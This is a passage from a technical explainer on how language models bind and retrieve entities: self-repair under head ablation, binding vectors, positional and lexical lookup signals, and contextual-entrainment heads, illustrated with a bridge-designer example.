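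McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head contributed to the margin before and after they removed the name movers. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation, and backup heads for part of the rest. In a 2026 rerun, Munigety again found that L10H7 works against the right name, but called it a backup head. Under the definitions used here, it is a negative head because it compensates by suppressing less, not by copying.

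The backup heads don't all behave alike. Of the eight that Wang and colleagues identified, four resembled name movers before the removal, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two mainly copied John, the wrong answer. If the backup heads were similarly mixed on the bridge prompt, removing the main copying heads could make the answer depend on heads that distinguish less reliably between Dahl and Moe.

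Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They replaced the output of whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. A later attention layer often compensated, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. These two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The deeper the replaced layer, the more of the compensation came from the feed-forward layers.

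In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of whole layers and tested the models on ordinary text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases, removing a head that had directly supported the correct token raised that token's logit.

Part of the repair comes from the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If the head contributed $c$ to a logit and its replacement contributes nothing, the change in that logit is

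$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,c .$$

If a head contributed 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing that contribution changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.50. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

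Rescaling restores much less of the margin between the two names' logits. With a margin of +2 and the same head and ratio, the margin changes by 0.04 − 0.51 = −0.47, so rescaling restores only 0.03. Rescaling enlarges both logits by the same factor, so it cannot alone change which name has the higher logit.

Individual feed-forward neurons also compensate when an earlier head's output is missing. Some normally offset part of that output, and they do so less when it is gone. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

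This kind of offsetting also happens when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream in seven model families. In five, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite directions. Feed-forward networks did most of the reversing.

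Patrawala and colleagues found that doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer's output point more strongly against it. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of what was missing, especially early in the network. They did not test competing names, and the pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the negative heads there. The results do suggest that removing a component from a Llama or Gemma model also changes the next layer's corrections.

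### How compensation biases ablation results

Suppose a copying head adds 3 to the margin between Dahl and Moe, and a suppressor that responds to it subtracts 1.5. Removing the copying head leaves the suppressor with less to act on, so it subtracts only 0.5.

| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Copying head removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copying head | +3.0 | 0.0 |
| Suppressor | −1.5 | −0.5 |
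| Everything else | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +2.0 | 0.0 |

The head's direct contribution falls by 3, but the margin falls by only 2. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. Applied to the margin, this gives −2 − (−3) = 1, which is the amount by which the suppressor's effect weakened. The change in the margin alone would therefore underestimate the head's direct contribution by a third.

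The same bias affects the search for heads that cause errors. If every sign in the table were reversed, the head would copy Moe and the intact margin would be −2. Removing the head would raise the margin by only 2, although the head had been pushing it down by 3. If backup heads then copied Moe in its place, the margin might hardly change, and the ablation would wrongly suggest that the head had not caused the error.

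Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still identify the most important heads, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and repair is usually incomplete. Moderately important heads are easier to misclassify. They also observe, though they did not test this systematically, that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to be repaired. If that holds generally, ablation would be less biased for the basic copying circuit than for heads like the name movers.

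Setting a head's output to zero tends to change the size of the residual stream more than replacing it with an average or the output from another text, so it causes more rescaling. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend either avoiding zeroing or holding the rescaling factor fixed. Path patching can also keep later heads' outputs fixed while the change reaches the logits. In the bridge example, that would measure the full contribution of 3, while an ordinary ablation measures the margin's fall of 2.

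## Swapping internal states to find how entities are bound and looked up

Interchange interventions, or swaps, can test what information a head passes on, whereas removing the head can show only that the model depends on it. Much of the evidence about binding comes from swaps.

### Matching binding vectors

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave LLaMA-30B short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city each person lives in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model must link Bob to Thailand rather than France.

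They proposed that the model adds matching tags to the two halves of each pair. In the bridge prompt, "Halden" and "Moe" would carry tag 0, and "Varden" and "Dahl" would carry tag 1. The internal state at "Dahl" is then roughly

$$\text{state}(\text{Dahl}) = f(\text{Dahl}) + b(1),$$

where $f$ represents the name itself and $b(1)$ is a binding vector, which depends only on the pair. To answer a question about Varden, the model looks for the name whose tag matches Varden's.

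To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two countries' binding vectors, averaging over 500 texts to cancel out the particular countries. They then swapped the binding vectors by adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. With only two candidates, accuracy near zero means the model consistently chose the other country. Swapping the people's vectors had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored accuracy to at least 0.97. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

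So a wrong binding is enough to produce the bridge error, even when the model has represented every name correctly. Errors can also occur without a full exchange of the vectors. When the researchers gave the two pairs similar binding vectors in LLaMA-13B, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. If two neighbouring passages received similar vectors, Moe and Dahl would be hard to tell apart.

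The vectors are fairly general. In a test with three pairs, where random guessing would score 0.33, vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the capitals task, compared with 0.88 for vectors from the capitals task itself. Vectors from a task about biographies reached only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question format in which the model used a different binding mechanism.

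### Place in a list as an address

Binding vectors explain how the model marks pairs, but not how it gets from the question to the answer. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced that route in Llama-7B. Their prompts placed seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q") and ended with, for example, "Box F contains the". They found 72 heads that work in four steps:

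1. At the first mention of "F", early heads collect information about the statement that contains it.
2. At the "F" in the question, other heads read that information.
3. At the last token, middle-layer heads bring it forward.
4. Later heads use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

Swaps showed that this chain carried the statement's position in the list, not the box's label or the object. With all other heads set to their average output, the 72 heads matched the full model's accuracy of 0.66, where guessing would score 0.14. Versions of the model trained further on arithmetic reached 0.82, largely with the same heads. The researchers attributed most of the gain to better positional information, so weak positional information may have caused some of the original model's errors.

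In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) described the final lookup more precisely. They studied three models, mainly Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In what they call a lookback, the model makes two copies of an ordering ID, a code for "first" or "second". It places one copy, the address, at the drink's token and moves the other, the pointer, to the end of the prompt. An attention head there matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink's name.

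In one swap, the original story's answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the other story's answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When the researchers copied the last token's state from the tea story into the coffee story at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. The copied state must therefore have represented "the first drink" rather than "tea". From layer 56 onwards, the same swap gave "tea", so the lookup takes place between layers 52 and 56.

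In the bridge prompt, a pointer that encoded "first" instead of "second" would lead the later heads to retrieve Moe. Those heads would still be working correctly, because they would be attending to the name the pointer specified.

### Three signals that can disagree

These two lookback experiments and the binding-vector swaps mostly used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger extended the lists to 20 statements and found that position was no longer enough to explain the answers. They identified three signals at the last token:

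- The positional signal specifies a place in the list, such as the tenth statement.
- The lexical signal specifies the item in the question, such as Varden, and leads to whatever the text binds to it.
- The reflexive signal points directly to the answer's own token, such as "Dahl".

The model needs the reflexive signal for some word orders. In "Dahl designed the Varden Bridge", the state at "Dahl" cannot contain "Varden", because attention only reaches earlier tokens. The later token "Varden" can store a pointer to "Dahl", which the "Varden" in the question then retrieves and passes to the last token.

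To separate the three signals, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which each one leads to a different answer:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the last token's state from the other prompt into the original, at the last layer before retrieval. The other prompt's answer is "pie", which is in second place. If the copied state specifies the second place, the model should answer "jam". If it specifies Ann, the model should answer "ale", and if it points to the token "pie", the model should answer "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the swap had no effect.

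The model might also answer "pie" because the copied state already contains the finished answer. The researchers therefore repeated the test with "cod", a word that is not in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they swapped the state before retrieval, but it did when they swapped it one layer later. So before retrieval, the state held a pointer to the answer rather than the answer itself, and the original prompt had no "cod" for it to point to.

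### What happens with twenty statements

The study tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks. The pattern was similar across models and tasks. With 20 statements, the positional signal controlled the answer almost completely when it specified the first or last place, but explained only about 20% of the answers when it specified a place in the middle.

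Many of the other answers matched none of the three predictions but clustered around the position given by the positional signal, becoming rarer with distance. For example, a signal for the tenth statement might produce the answer from the ninth or eleventh. This resembles the bridge error in that the answer comes from a neighbouring passage, though here the researchers had deliberately made the signals conflict.

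The signal that took over in the middle depended on word order. The model relied mainly on the lexical signal when the answer came last in its statement, as in "The designer of the Varden Bridge was Dahl", and on the reflexive signal when the answer came first.

Lists with more statements also have more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler to the length of a 20-statement list. The padding changed the results only slightly, so the number of statements mattered more than the number of tokens. Cheng and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about conflicting records in their small models.

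### Adding the three signals together

*Mixing Mechanisms* combines the signals in one equation for the logit of the candidate in statement $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i \mid i_P,\, \sigma(i_P)^2\right) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to statements $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises neighbouring candidates. Each of the other terms raises a single candidate, because $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. In a list of $n$ statements, the width of the bell curve depends on the position it is centred on:

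$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma .$$

The weights and the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the equation to the model's responses.

Suppose that $w_{\text{pos}}$ is 20, $w_{\text{lex}}$ is 3 and the reflexive weight is negligible. A swap makes the positional signal point to statement 10 and the lexical signal to statement 4. If $\sigma$ is 3 in the middle of the list, the positional signal's bell curve adds 2.66 to candidate 10, 2.52 to candidates 9 and 11, and 0.36 to candidate 4. The lexical signal adds 3 to candidate 4, which gives it the highest score, 3.36. If the positional signal points to statement 1 instead, where $\sigma$ might be 0.5, it adds 15.96 to candidate 1, which then scores much higher than candidate 4.

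The researchers fitted the equation to Gemma-2-2B's answers to questions about musicians. They made 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and held out some combinations for testing. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical, the equation scored 0.95 on average. A model that used position alone, with all the probability on one statement, scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all candidates as equally likely, because Gemma so often chose a different statement.

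Much of the fit depends on the width of the bell curve. Replacing the curve with a single spike lowered the score to about 0.85. Removing the lexical term lowered the score to 0.75 when the answer came last in its statement, but hardly changed it when the answer came first. These scores measure how well the equation predicts the effects of swaps, not how well it predicts the model's mistakes on ordinary prompts.

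The signals also interact in ways the equation leaves out. The lexical signal has a stronger effect when its target is close to the positional signal's target, and a weaker one when its target is close to the reflexive signal's.

### Filler text and the layers where lookup occurs

Documents are rarely bare lists, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", that named none of the entities the model had to track. They tested Gemma-2-2B with up to 500 tokens of filler between statements, or about 10,000 tokens of filler in total.

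Moderate amounts of filler changed little. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal and the near misses around it accounted for slightly more of the answers. The positional signal also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, it had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the very first statement. A long prompt may therefore weaken the signal that identifies the bridge by name and blur the one that identifies it by its position in the list. The researchers suggest that this could help explain why models use the middle of long prompts poorly.

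*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) found that another trace of binding fades with distance. Its prompts gave a target and a distractor different colours, and it used probes to try to read the colours from the state at the target's token. The target's colours were only slightly easier to read than the distractor's, and this advantage vanished within about 16 filler sentences. The model seems to look up bindings in the original text instead of keeping a copy, so a failed probe at a later token does not mean the binding is lost.

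*Mixing Mechanisms* also blocked attention between chosen tokens to trace how the signals reach the end of the prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the signals reach the last token by layers 16 to 18, just before the model retrieves the answer. In layers 11 to 16, blocking the last token's attention to the item named in the question reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking its attention to the token right after that item reduced accuracy to 8%.

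The reflexive signal requires the item in the question to first attend to its earlier mention in the text, in layers 8 to 12. Blocking this attention reduced accuracy to 6%. The lexical signal doesn't depend on this step. When the answer was not the first item in its statement, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the question's item was blocked, in every layer, from attending to any item in the list. For "Dahl designed the Varden Bridge", the lookup could therefore go wrong while the model is still processing "Varden" in the question, several layers before the last token retrieves a name.

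### Newer designs rely less on position

All nine models in that study encode token positions with RoPE, which rotates the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position, and they apply it the same way in every layer. Some newer models use different position settings in different layers, or leave position encoding out of some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) ran the same swaps on 22 models of both kinds.

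The positional signal was the most common of the three in all 13 models with uniform RoPE, while either the lexical or the reflexive signal was the most common in each of the nine mixed designs. The positional signal's share of the answers that one of the three signals explained ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models with 665 million parameters, all trained with the same settings. In the mixed design, half the layers used RoPE and attended only to nearby tokens, while the other half attended to the whole text without position encoding. This design lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 to 0.14. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens without removing RoPE had no such effect.

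They then tested how well the models could choose between similar candidates. Each text contained four keys, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", with a value for each, and the model had to return the value for one of them.

| Words shared by the keys | Uniform RoPE | Mixed design |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 of 4 | 97.0% | 88.2% |
| 1 of 4 | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 70.8% | 52.6% |

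On a task of returning several values for the same key, the mixed design did better, scoring 80.8% against 35.0%. It was good at finding relevant text but worse at choosing between similar items. That weakness matters for passages about the Halden Bridge and the Varden Bridge, whose names differ by one word. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the wrong answers were values belonging to other keys, and the small models may not represent large ones.

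### When the text reports a change

In the experiments described so far, each fact stays true throughout the prompt. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added instructions to put objects into boxes, remove them or move them, and then asked what one box contained.

The models did not appear to keep an updated record of all the boxes. At the last token of the prompt in CodeLlama-13B, probes could determine with almost 90% accuracy whether a mentioned object was in the box in question, but the accuracy of probes for identifying each object's box stayed below 30%. The model seemed to gather the relevant facts only after the prompt specified the box.

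An intervention that only partly worked produced errors like those in the 20-statement lists. When an instruction put a new object into a box, the object's token carried the information that the object was now there. The researchers erased this information to make the model leave out the new object but still name the original one. The model often named neither, and in about 80% of these errors it named an object one place away from the right one in the list. The positional signal had apparently remained after the erasure and spread to neighbouring objects.

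The model had a different weakness in handling removal instructions. It marked the removed object without linking the mark to the box the object came from, so the object's score fell for every box. In one test, the hat was in Box 3 and the instruction was to remove it from Box 0. CodeLlama-13B then left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. When two boxes held the same kind of object and the instruction removed it from one, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of the other in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%.

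If passages work the same way, a statement that Dahl had withdrawn from the Halden project could make the model less likely to name him as the designer of the Varden Bridge. This would lower the margin without any error in binding or lookup. Tang and colleagues did not test such passages.

### How binding develops in training

A model's training text partly determines whether it forms usable binding vectors. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", which should continue with "tall". They then swapped the binding information and counted how often the answer switched to the other word.

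The answer always switched when any token could serve as a person or as a description, but it switched in 44% of cases when each token had only one role throughout training. With a vocabulary of only five tokens, it switched in 23% of cases. The type of network mattered less, since the answer also always switched in a network without attention.

Ordinary text is somewhat like the restricted training, because the name of a bridge rarely serves as the name of its designer. But ordinary text is also far more varied, so it is hard to predict from these artificial sequences how reliably a large model will bind entities.

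### Which signal would return Moe

On an ordinary prompt, the three signals should all point to the same passage. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma-2-2B consistently named the right entity. At least one signal normally has to be wrong for the model to answer "Moe".

Imagine 20 short passages about bridges, with Halden's in ninth place and Varden's in tenth. Each passage ends with the designer's name, so the reflexive signal is again negligible. With the same illustrative weights as before, the equation gives these logits:

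| Signals | Dahl | Moe | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both point to Varden | 5.66 | 2.52 | +3.14 |
| No lexical signal; positional points to Varden | 2.66 | 2.52 | +0.14 |
| No lexical signal; positional points to Halden | 2.52 | 2.66 | −0.14 |
| Lexical points to Halden; positional points to Varden | 2.66 | 5.52 | −2.86 |

A blurred positional signal greatly reduces the margin but cannot make it negative by itself, because the bell curve is still highest at the right passage. A small disturbance, such as a suppression head that lowers Dahl's logit by 0.2, could then change the answer. The positional signal itself favours Moe only if its centre shifts. This is most likely in the middle of a long run of similar passages, and even then a modest lexical signal would correct it. With only the two original passages, one is first and the other is last. The positional signal is sharpest at those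 positions, so blurring is an unlikely explanation.

A misdirected lexical signal does more damage. This could happen if the model treated "Varden" and "Halden" as nearly the same word, and the similar-keys test suggests that newer model designs may be more prone to this. If the passages put the designer first, as in "Moe designed the Halden Bridge", the reflexive signal could fail in the same way, but only if "Varden" in the question attended to "Halden" and picked up the pointer to Moe.

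These predictions assume that passages behave like entries in a list. But real passages each contain many facts, in different orders, so it is unclear what would count as the tenth entry.

### Errors that occur without a swap

Swaps can establish that a state causes an answer, but only for the prompt pairs the researchers designed. Most of these experiments also provide little evidence of how often the signals go wrong without a swap, because the models rarely made mistakes. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger report in *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, the slides presented with their study, that accuracy stayed above 98% as the lists grew, even while the models relied less on position. The lookback experiments used only stories for which the model had answered correctly.

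Harder tasks do produce natural errors, which occur without any intervention. Tang and colleagues observed that CodeLlama-13B sometimes added objects from neighbouring boxes to its answer after a removal instruction. These errors are consistent with a blurred positional signal, but Tang and colleagues did not trace them to one. Ravulapalli and colleagues used probes to study natural errors directly in lists of eight pairs.

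Some large models also choose the wrong candidate in very short texts. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested sentences in which a single word had to carry information about two entities. The study counted only answers that named one of two objects, so every error was a choice of the wrong candidate. Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 all made such errors regularly, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable of the models tested. Most models were almost perfect on a control version in which no single word had to carry information about both entities. A passage that named Dahl as the designer of one bridge and the builder of another would similarly require one name to carry information about two bridges.

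## Removing heads when an earlier fact competes with the answer

Ablation can test whether a wrong candidate loses its advantage when certain heads stop contributing. The largest experiments of this kind use prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Tokyo is the distractor. Unlike the bridge example, where both Dahl and Moe are in the passages, the prompt does not contain the gold answer, Beijing, so the model has to supply it from memory.

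### Contextual entrainment

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that a token's logit rises merely because the token appeared earlier in the prompt. They call this contextual entrainment. To measure it, they asked factual questions with and without a short piece of text in front. The text was a true fact of the same kind about another subject, a true fact from an unrelated domain, or a single random word such as "Promotion". These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

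| Text before the question | Distractor's logit | Correct answer's logit | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same kind of fact | 8.94 → 13.02 | 16.72 → 17.47 | 7.78 → 4.45 |
| Unrelated fact | 3.05 → 7.96 | 16.68 → 15.45 | 13.63 → 7.49 |
| Random word | 3.19 → 7.19 | 16.69 → 15.52 | 13.50 → 8.33 |

Even a random word gained 4 logits, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 55. The distractor also gained in GPT-2 XL and three other Llama models. But the average margin in the table stays well above zero, so entrainment usually narrowed the correct answer's lead without reversing it.

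The same kind of fact also made the correct answer a little more likely, apparently by showing what type of answer was needed. When Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of", its top predictions included "love" and "football". Putting a sentence about the language of Russia before the prompt moved its predictions towards Spanish.

False statements had a larger effect than true ones. Placed before a question about Greece's continent, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Entrainment therefore depends partly on what the text means, although it also occurs with random words.

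### Copying without a repeated cue

Unlike induction, entrainment needs no repeated cue, since nothing in the question matches the text around a lone "Promotion".

Parallel facts can lead to copying through both entrainment and induction. In the Japan and China prompt, "is" comes before "Tokyo" and again at the end, so an induction head could also copy "Tokyo". In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by removing the earlier cue while keeping the candidate token, its position and the final cue the same. Copying weakened but did not disappear. They also point out that one head can do both kinds of copying.

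### Searching for heads with trainable switches

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, too many to test every combination. Testing them one at a time would miss how they interact, including the self-repair that can hide a head's effect. Niu and colleagues therefore gave every head an on-off switch and trained all the switches together, leaving the model's weights unchanged. A head that is off adds nothing to the residual stream.

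Each head $i$ has a trainable number $a_i$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts into a probability of being off. At each training step, the method randomly sets the switches according to these probabilities, runs the model and calculates a loss. With $m_{\text{off}}$ as the margin under the current switch settings and $|H|$ as the number of heads, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -m_{\text{off}} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{i}\sigma(a_i).$$

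The first term rewards a larger margin, and the second penalizes switching off many heads. A binary switch has no useful gradient, so the method updates $a_i$ using the gradient of a smooth approximation.

Niu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which makes the penalty weak: switching off one more head adds less than 0.001 to the loss. To keep the sets small, they also chose the stage of training that combined a large effect with few heads. They then tested the chosen heads on facts they had not used in the search.

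The objective rewards any increase in the margin, so it could select either a head that copies the distractor or one that suppresses the correct answer. Distinguishing the two requires inspecting each logit separately.

### Results for capitals and other relations

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Switching them off gave these averages on the test questions:

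| | No distractor | Distractor | Distractor, 36 heads off |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answer's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's average rank | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,289.6 |

Ablating these heads raised the correct answer's margin over the distractor by 5.51, of which 4.98 came from a fall in the distractor's logit. The heads had therefore mainly been promoting the distractor rather than suppressing the correct answer. But the correct answer already ranked first without the ablation, with an average rank of 1.00 in all three conditions, so the result does not show that ablation corrects errors.

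In one example, the prompt said "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. Berlin ranked second among the next tokens and Moscow fourth. With the heads off, Berlin fell to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. Berlin was not in the prompt, so these heads affect names associated with the prompt's content as well as names copied from it.

Niu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 15 relations. The number of heads ranged from 30 for the languages of countries to 110 for products and the companies that made them. The margin rose least for languages, from 6.20 to 8.95, and most for products, from 3.62 to 16.47.

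### Side effects

Niu and colleagues also tested how removing the 36 heads affected the model on other tasks. On spelling correction and translation with a few worked examples, accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points when they counted the model as right if the correct answer was among its top three. On ten subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test, average accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.5%.

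The effect on recalling facts without a distractor is less clear. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 72.0% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks and from 71.0% to 63.5% for company headquarters, but it rose from 37.0% to 60.3% for the languages of countries. Niu and colleagues considered this measure unreliable because some questions have several good answers, such as the color of an apple. This explains the landmark result less well, since a landmark is usually in only one country.

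They instead checked whether the correct answer was among the top three or top ten tokens, and found little loss. However, the reported top-three and top-ten figures after the ablation are identical for all 15 relations. This would be a surprising coincidence and may be a mistake in the table, so the damage to factual recall could be greater than reported.

### True facts and a shared set of heads

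In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) used only true parallel facts, such as the one about Tokyo. Their 19 relations fell into four families: associations such as countries and capitals, attributes such as colour, parts and wholes, and categories such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird". They ran a similar search on Llama-3.1-8B, for each relation separately and for mixtures of relations, and kept the 80 highest-ranked heads each time.

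They measured how much of the lost margin an ablation restored:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{off}} - m_{\text{distracted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{distracted}}}.$$

Here $m_{\text{clean}}$ is the margin without the distracting fact, $m_{\text{distracted}}$ is the margin with it, and $m_{\text{off}}$ is the margin with the fact present and the heads off. They included only cases where the model favoured the correct answer on the clean prompt and the fact lowered the margin by at least 0.5, which left 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts.

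| 80 heads switched off | Average recovery |
|---|---:|
| Found by searching all relations together | 1.464 |
| Found by searching the tested relation | 1.404 |
| Found by searching the tested relation's family | 1.306 |
| Rarely found by the searches on single relations | 0.082 |
| Random | −0.091 |

A recovery of 1 means that the margin has returned to its value on the clean prompt. It can exceed 1 because nothing stops the ablation from raising the margin further. The capital-city averages of Niu and colleagues show how this happens:

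$$R = \frac{13.20 - 7.69}{10.76 - 7.69} \approx 1.79.$$

Switching off the heads lowered the distractor's logit to slightly below its original level. The correct answer's logit kept the increase it got from having a similar fact in the prompt, and rose a little further. Some of the gain in margin did not depend on the distractor, since switching off the same heads without it raised the margin from 10.76 to 11.62.

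Small denominators can also inflate the average recovery. If a distractor lowers the margin by only 0.5, an ablation that raises it by 1 has a recovery of 2. In Zheng and Shi's results, attribute relations had the smallest average loss of margin, 2.69, and the highest recovery from the shared heads, 1.801. Part-whole relations had the largest loss, 4.77, and the lowest recovery, 1.028. A recovery of 1.464 therefore does not mean that the ablation fixed every error.

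In another test, Zheng and Shi replaced the shared heads' outputs at the last position with those from the clean prompt, instead of zeroing the heads. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin, compared with 6.5% for rarely found heads. The shared heads thus carry much of the distractor's influence to the last position, but zeroing them everywhere also changes other things.

### Are the heads specific to one relation?

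Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation or task, because each search found a different set. Removing the capital-city heads also usually worked less well on other relations than removing those relations' own heads. For company headquarters, removing the capital-city heads raised the margin from 3.94 to 6.81, while removing the headquarters heads raised it to 14.68. This comparison is uneven, however, because it compares 36 heads with 90.

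Other results from the same study suggest that different relations share many of the same heads. Switching off the capital-city heads raised the margin for all 14 other relations. For the largest city in a country, it raised the margin from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as high as the 13.35 reached by switching off that relation's own heads.

The search is also unstable. Niu and colleagues repeated it five times for capital cities and got sets of 60 to 96 heads, compared with 36 in the main experiment. The overlap between two sets, measured as the heads in both divided by the heads in either, ranged from 0.32 to 0.55. This is far above the 0.03 to 0.05 expected by chance, but two searches on the same relation can still select quite different heads. Different sets for different relations are therefore weak evidence that the heads are specific to those relations. Niu and colleagues suggest that backup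 components may explain the variation.

Zheng and Shi argue for a shared core. Of the 80 heads found by searching all relations together, 75 also appeared in at least one of the 19 relation-specific sets. This is less striking than it sounds. If each relation-specific set consisted of 80 random heads, about 63 of the 80 would still appear at least once:

$$80\left[1-\left(1-\frac{80}{1024}\right)^{19}\right] \approx 63.$$

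The average overlap is better evidence, because the shared set had about 33 heads in common with each relation-specific set, compared with 6 expected by chance. Heads that the searches found more often also had larger effects. The 80 heads found most often had a recovery of 1.350, close to the full shared set's 1.464 and far above the 0.082 for rarely found heads. The overlap was similarly strong in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

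The type of relation still matters. Heads found for one relation raised the margin by 4.72 on that relation, 3.16 on others in the same family and 2.80 on relations from other families. A mixed set of 40 shared heads, 20 for the family and 20 for the relation performed best, with a recovery of 1.550. Together, the two studies support the idea of a shared core of heads, plus heads that matter more for some relations than for others.

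Removing the shared set also did less damage to factual recall. Without a distractor, the original model had the correct answer among its top three tokens 82.9% of the time. Turning off the shared heads raised this to 84.1%, while turning off Zheng and Shi's 80 capital-city heads lowered it to 72.2%. A search on one relation may pick up heads that the model needs for ordinary recall, whereas a mixed search favours heads that help across many relations.

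The heads that promote a distractor may also differ from those that weaken the correct answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* looked for intrusion heads, which attend to unrelated text and contribute less to the correct answer when that text is present. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads were among the 36 capital-city entrainment heads. This is only weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because the expected overlap by chance is less than one head. The groups differ clearly in position, though, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

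### Entrainment of whole sentences

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, studied whole sentences in 26 models. A typical prompt says "Paris is part of France" and then asks which country Tokyo is in. They measured how much more likely the model becomes to repeat the sentence about Paris. For a sentence $c$ of $|c|$ tokens and a question $q$, the measure is

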